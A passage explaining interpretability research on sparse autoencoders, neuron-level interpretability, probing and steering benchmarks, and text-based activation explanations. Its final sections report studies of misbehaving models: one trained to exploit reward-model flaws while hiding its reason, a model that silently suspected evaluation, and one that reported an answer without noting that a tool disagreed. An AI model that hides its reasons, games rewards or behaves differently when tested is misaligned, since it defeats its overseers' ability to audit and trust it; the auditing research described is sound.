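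To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and set everything else at that layer to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about that day.

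### How a dictionary tiles a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curved feature. It can use a small, fixed group of latents that span the space containing the curve. If activations are non-negative, three latents are enough for a circle. Alternatively, the dictionary can tile the curve, with each latent responding to only one stretch of it.

The sparsity objective favors tiling, in which many latents each cover a small part of a continuous feature. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the latents are at equal angles, adding latents reduces the reconstruction error when only one is active per point. When two are active, the latents can reconstruct every point exactly, but adding more still lowers the L1 penalty because each point lies closer to a latent's direction.

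| Latents around the circle | Average squared error, one active | L1 midway between two latents, both active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Tiling also leaves error that a linear map mostly cannot predict. With eight latents and one active at a time, the error changes direction every time the point passes a latent, and the best linear map would explain only about 5% of it. Curvature is therefore a possible cause of the persistent part of the error in real models. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) adds some support from 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The shape of a layer's activations, including how curved they are, predicted how quickly reconstruction improved with dictionary size. This correlation across layers doesn't establish that curvature causes the error.

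Tiling could also use up latents that rarer features need. Suppose a curved feature is present in 1% of inputs, and one more latent would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.01. That latent would lower the average loss by 0.0001. A latent for a feature present in one input in 100,000 would lower the average loss by only 0.00001, even if it lowered the loss on that input by 1. The autoencoder therefore reduces its average loss more by adding another tile for the curved feature.

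Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes serious. A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape. They assume that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and that *n* latents reduce the loss on one feature to *n*^−*β*. If *β* is less than *α*, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)), where *N* is the dictionary size, so the share of latents that go to new features shrinks as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

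Nobody knows *α* or *β* for a real model. Michaud and colleagues also found that further tiling soon stopped helping when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. The weekday activations in GPT-2 vary in this way, forming a shape closer to a cone than a circle, so the worst case may not apply to them.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. All five represented curved features with many overlapping latents rather than a small, fixed group. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of the two strategies dilution. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. A person looking at one of these latents on its own would probably not guess that it was part of a timeline.

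This may also help explain why repeated runs produce different dictionaries. Rotating all the tiles around a circle gives a different dictionary that works just as well, much like the rotated colour dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in different runs covered much the same space.

If the natural unit is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find the groups. Cosine similarity is unreliable for this, because latents that cover opposite sides of the same circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a statistical model of which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, plus an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They describe this approach as a workaround until methods exist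 that look for such shapes directly.

### Whether the circle means anything between the days

A model's activations for the seven days of the week can lie on a circle without the model using the points in between. The original evidence that Mistral does use them was that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved its activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

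Researchers moved the activation around the circle of weekdays at a constant speed in layer 2 and watched the effect in later layers. The model's response changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. Earlier work had found a smooth response, but it had changed activations in a layer close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the difference.

Clock time had a real but small effect. It shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model had to predict the hour of a train on Wednesday, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation from one of the days towards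 the centre of the circle, rather than into the gap between them.

If the gaps are empty, a dictionary with one latent per weekday is a reasonable description, although it hides the order of the days. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. They also acknowledge that it's not yet certain how reliably a weak response to small changes identifies the states a model normally uses.

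Another result casts doubt on whether models calculate with these circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it adds the numbers in base 10, getting 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. The earlier edits to the circle are compatible with this. They showed that models use a position on the circle to identify the day or month named in the prompt, but not that they get the answer by moving around the circle.

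### Separable directions and functional directions

The months are an example of a more general problem. In a later comment on the Conjecture post, Lee Sharkey wrote that sparse autoencoders find directions that can be separated in the activations, but these need not be the units the network uses. He thought the latents were probably too fine-grained.

An autoencoder trained only on activations has no information about what later layers do with them. In the three-colour example, if the next layer reads only the first coordinate, which is 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, then green and blue have the same effect on the rest of the network. The autoencoder would still learn separate directions for them, because they form separate rays in the data. Those directions would correctly describe the activations, but the difference between green and blue would play no part in the later computation.

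Researchers can check individual latents against the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which output tokens each latent's direction promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigeration". Switching off latents of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B changed the score of the expected token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents of matched size without a coherent group.

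Many latents therefore do something the model depends on. The figure of a quarter depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, and the other latents may still be useful, since a latent can also affect which positions attention layers attend to.

A successful edit along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and co-workers, which a two-coordinate version illustrates. The first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it doesn't affect later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect later layers. The component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) therefore tracks the concept perfectly. Take an input without the concept, (−1, 0), and replace its component along the diagonal with the component from an input that has the concept. The result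 is (0, 1). The output changes, but only because the edit set the second coordinate to 1, a value it never takes in normal use.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

A transcoder responds to Sharkey's objection by imitating a computation instead of a state. It has the same wide, sparse hidden layer as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

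MLP(*h*) ≈ *D* ReLU(*Wh* + *c*) + *b*

If the MLP layer's output depends only on the first coordinate, green and blue of equal strength produce the same output, so the transcoder doesn't need separate latents for them. Each latent also represents a step in the computation, with an encoder row for the input it detects and a decoder column for the output it adds.

A transcoder still only approximates the layer. It has its own reconstruction error, and it can match the layer's outputs on ordinary text without computing them the same way. Training it to be sparse likewise favors merging a general feature into a more specific one.

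Parameter decomposition goes further and, as Shi and colleagues describe it, tries to split the trained weights themselves into a sum of simple pieces, *W* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + …, only a few of which matter on any one input. In the colour example, no piece would need to use the second coordinate, because the weights on it are zero. But a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so this approach needs an assumption about which pieces count as simple, just as dictionary learning needs sparsity to choose between factorisations.

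### The case for reading neurons directly

A network's own MLP neurons are functional units that need no decomposition, and researchers avoided using them mainly because they seemed to be hopeless mixtures of features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had largely been a mistake. The essay is informal and presents the argument as a working hypothesis. It carries some weight because Cammarata helped find the examples that persuaded the field that neurons were mixtures, including the circuit in "Zoom In" that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he misread that circuit, because nothing later in the network reads the combination back out.

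His most striking evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier from that work, with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% are in the retrained version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things, which is what the superposition hypothesis would suggest.

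For language models, Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to weak tools and to neurons that come to respond to related things during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the final examples might call it polysemantic. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

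In the smallest toy model, one number stores two unrelated features with opposite signs, the simplest form of superposition. An auditor who counts the positive and negative poles separately would record two clean units. Cammarata says the percentages also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and how closely related two jobs must be to count as one.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

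- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.
- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
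- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

The last test is stronger than the usual description scores because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which removes one of the main advantages of a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in response to both the password-cracking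 tool John the Ripper and questions about the fourth Gospel, although its inputs alone suggest a mixture of unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### What neurons do not cover

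The sparsity result looks less impressive across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, while the model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron might therefore be readable while the explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow.

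testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was partly meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen. A neuron's description comes from the text that researchers happened to examine, and its strongest activations there may not reveal what it does in a rare and dangerous case. Descriptions of latents have the same weakness.

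The strongest reason to keep looking for directions is that much of a transformer has no neurons to interpret. Everything one layer passes to the next, including the weekday circle and Gemma's first-letter directions, goes through the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. Even if every MLP neuron had one clear function, thousands of them would still add their outputs to the same vector, along with the attention layers.

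A model can have superposition in its residual stream and still have interpretable neurons. Shi and colleagues review a proof that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. Superposition could therefore be common where a model stores information and much rarer in the neurons that compute it. Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons, while most of the dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and Pythia discussed here were trained on the residual stream.

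## Comparison with labelled methods and with other unsupervised ones

A dictionary can be useful even if its directions are not exactly the ones a model uses. In 2025, several groups compared latents with simpler methods at detecting concepts in a model's activations and at steering, which means changing the model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Simpler methods that use labels usually did better. The evidence is more favourable to dictionaries for finding concepts that nobody has named yet.

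### Detecting known concepts

An encoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. Any advantage they have over raw activations must come from making a concept easier to learn. When one latent tracks the concept, a classifier might need only a few examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder latents with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's activation vector at layer 20. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They also trained five standard classifiers, including logistic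 regression and a small neural network, on the raw activations.

Each classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With so many tasks and methods, some latent-based probes would win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data and then applies it to the test data. They ran the simulation with and without latent-based probes among the options. With up to 1,024 balanced examples per task, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded.

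They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Few examples:** as few as two for training.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half the training labels changed at random.
- **Shifted data:** test examples that differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and on shifted data they did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. One latent, described as responding to "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Absorption can cause similar failures within one language.

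Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, latent-based probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the probes on raw activations still used only the last token. Once these probes could learn which tokens to attend to, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that latents repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

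Probe performance rose slightly with newer autoencoder designs, but across the eight tested, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, the trend was too small to be statistically significant. Chanin later found that this collection of tasks was the most reliable of the SAEBench tests he audited. With one latent per task, an accuracy difference of 0.004 between two autoencoders is more than scoring noise, whereas the older version with five datasets needs a much larger difference. The newer collection still did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

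### Google DeepMind's reassessment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that lowered the priority of this research in March 2025, had concentrated on one safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This included requests with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safety training. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model complied.

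They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included jailbreaks that the probes had not seen and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalise best, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations generalised better than probes on the autoencoders' latents, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar examples, but they were distinctly worse on the new data. The autoencoders' original training data had no chatbot conversations, and further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap.

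The reconstruction error contained some of the relevant information. When a linear probe was trained on reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of example, but by 0.048 on the new data.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did poorly. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts rather than a feature of its own, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The dictionary may also lack some of the right directions, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones.

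They said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered negative results on steering, other detection tasks and removing dangerous knowledge, and noted that the few clear successes came from narrow settings. They concluded that the method was unlikely to transform interpretability soon and suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected it to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and they recommended studying its limitations instead of further improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

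They had used dictionary learning to explore their own data. In an early version of that data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe to generalise.

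### Steering towards known concepts

To steer a model, researchers choose a direction *w* and a strength *α*, and replace the activation vector *h* with *h* + *αw* while the model writes. With a dictionary, *w* is a latent's decoder direction. With labelled examples, the simplest choice is the difference in means:

*w* = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

In the three-colour example, suppose every point has strength 1 and the non-red points are split equally between green and blue. The red points average (1, 0) and the others average (−0.5, 0). The difference is (1.5, 0), which lies exactly along the red direction.

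*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each should have had a matching latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept. The labelled methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which did not express the concept.

For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5. For each method and concept, the test used the steering strength that had worked best on separate instructions.

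| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting means asking a language model to detect the concept or express it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

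The latents detected concepts poorly mostly because their descriptions were poor. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labels to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for producing it. An autoencoder's encoder rows and decoder columns differ for a similar reason.

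Latents can steer much better when researchers choose them differently. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This suggests that the earlier comparison underrated the dictionaries, but the improvement depends on supervision, and LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results. They also found evidence that good steering may not require very sparse codes.

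A comparison of methods for controlling a model's output language had a similar result. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) uses the same 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and scores whether a response is in the intended language and relevant to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, a difference in means computed from raw activations scored 84.5, while a version based on an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3.

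Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these figures do not isolate the effect of the dictionary. The raw-activation result came from layer 20 and the autoencoder result from layer 25, and the two methods were not tested on the same set of layers. One complete procedure worked better than the other on this benchmark, but the difference in layer could explain part of the 42-point gap.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

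All of these tests start with a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the negative results. Researchers who already know the concept can write a prompt or collect labelled examples. A dictionary helps when they want to find out which concept explains something, because they then need a list of candidates and the dictionary provides one.

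"Unknown" here can describe a familiar concept whose effect a researcher doesn't know. People understand surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines attract more readers.

One of their two main examples is a method, developed in work led by Movva, for finding out what makes headlines successful. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that each represent a whole headline.
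2. Select the latents that best predict how much engagement a headline received.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

The method uses engagement data but doesn't need headlines labelled for particular concepts. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or selecting coordinates of the original vectors, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

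The other example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet. The first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Experiments that changed the activations supported this. The latents had to be specific, because a latent for animals in general would not have shown that the model had planned a particular rhyme. The study used close relatives of sparse autoencoders, which Peng, Movva and colleagues count as the same kind of method.

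Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses. A latent for protest headlines that misses half of them is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers. The researcher can then label headlines for protest directly and test the idea without the latent.

Such checks catch false leads, but they do not reveal concepts that the dictionary missed. Dictionary learning can therefore help with the original aim of finding dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to label, but it cannot show that a behaviour is absent.

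A benchmark with labels can't measure this ability, because someone has already chosen the concept. In the three-colour example, a benchmark might ask which points are red. A labelled probe would get a perfect score, and a dictionary could at best equal it. The dictionary would also contain green and blue, but finding them wouldn't raise its score. A fairer test would be to hide something in the data or the model and see whether researchers could find it without being told what to look for.

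Labelled probes can also reveal unexpected flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. But an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw. However, a probe gives only one direction for each question, while a dictionary can separate several patterns that contribute to the answer.

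Latents did slightly better on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The output of one latent for bad grammar did not match many of the labels, and those labels were often wrong. An ordinary probe also revealed the mislabelling. But on the sentences that a majority of three language models classified as mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than either a probe with 128 latents or one on raw activations, because a single latent has little capacity to fit errors in its training labels.

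Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that dictionaries may still become useful for those too. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a labelled probe or direction when the target is known, and considering an autoencoder when a reusable list of concepts would help with discovery or with many different questions.

### Turning activations into text

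Dictionaries are no longer the only way to explore activations without choosing a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an alternative from Anthropic that replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the language model under study:

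1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces a new activation vector.

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained to make the new vector match the original. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the squared error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass back through its choice of words. It receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

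This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The method needs no labels for particular concepts, but these summaries influence what the descriptions look like and may bias what they mention.

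The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. The two models in each system did not seem to be using a hidden code, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

### What the descriptions revealed

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This suggested that the model had inferred that the user was probably a native Russian speaker, and it led the researchers to look for a particular mistake in the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

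The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any mentioned such a suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its own text. This share fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. It is useful for comparing evaluations, but it isn't the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

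They then ran a test that a labelled benchmark can't provide. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Its training included invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it learned to act on most of them while hiding the reason. An AI agent investigated the model with various tools and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws.

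Agents with the text-based method could find this root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with any combination of tools. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, while the autoencoder had trained only on general text. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents. The text-based method also did little to help agents find more of the model's habits, and gave no advantage when they could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents.

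### What is lost without directions

The verbalizers' descriptions often contained made-up details, such as the name of a historical source that was not in the text, and training did not make this less common. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than specific details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were also more reliable. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may also infer something that is not in the activation vector. A latent's activation is computed with a simple formula, so this risk is much smaller, although people can still misread what the latent means.

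Researchers also can't trace a sentence in the description back to part of the activation vector. They can use a latent's direction to calculate which tokens the latent promotes or how it affects later layers. To steer with a description, they have to edit the text, reconstruct a vector from each version and use the difference between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching changes elsewhere in the description. The edit changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

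The two approaches can work together. In another case, a code-execution tool was rigged to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its own answer before using the tool. The researchers then used sparse latents to help confirm this, by tracing how a latent for "ends with 91" contributed to the final answer.

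Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation vector also takes a lot of compute, which makes covering every token impractical in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An encoder needs only one pass of simple arithmetic per vector.

Text can express ideas that have no latent in a fixed dictionary, and the verbalizer might read information that the model does not store along directions. But there is no finite list of descriptions to search. If no description mentions deception, the verbalizer may have left it out, or the model may be unable to put it into words. The researchers give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model might be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it in the activations.
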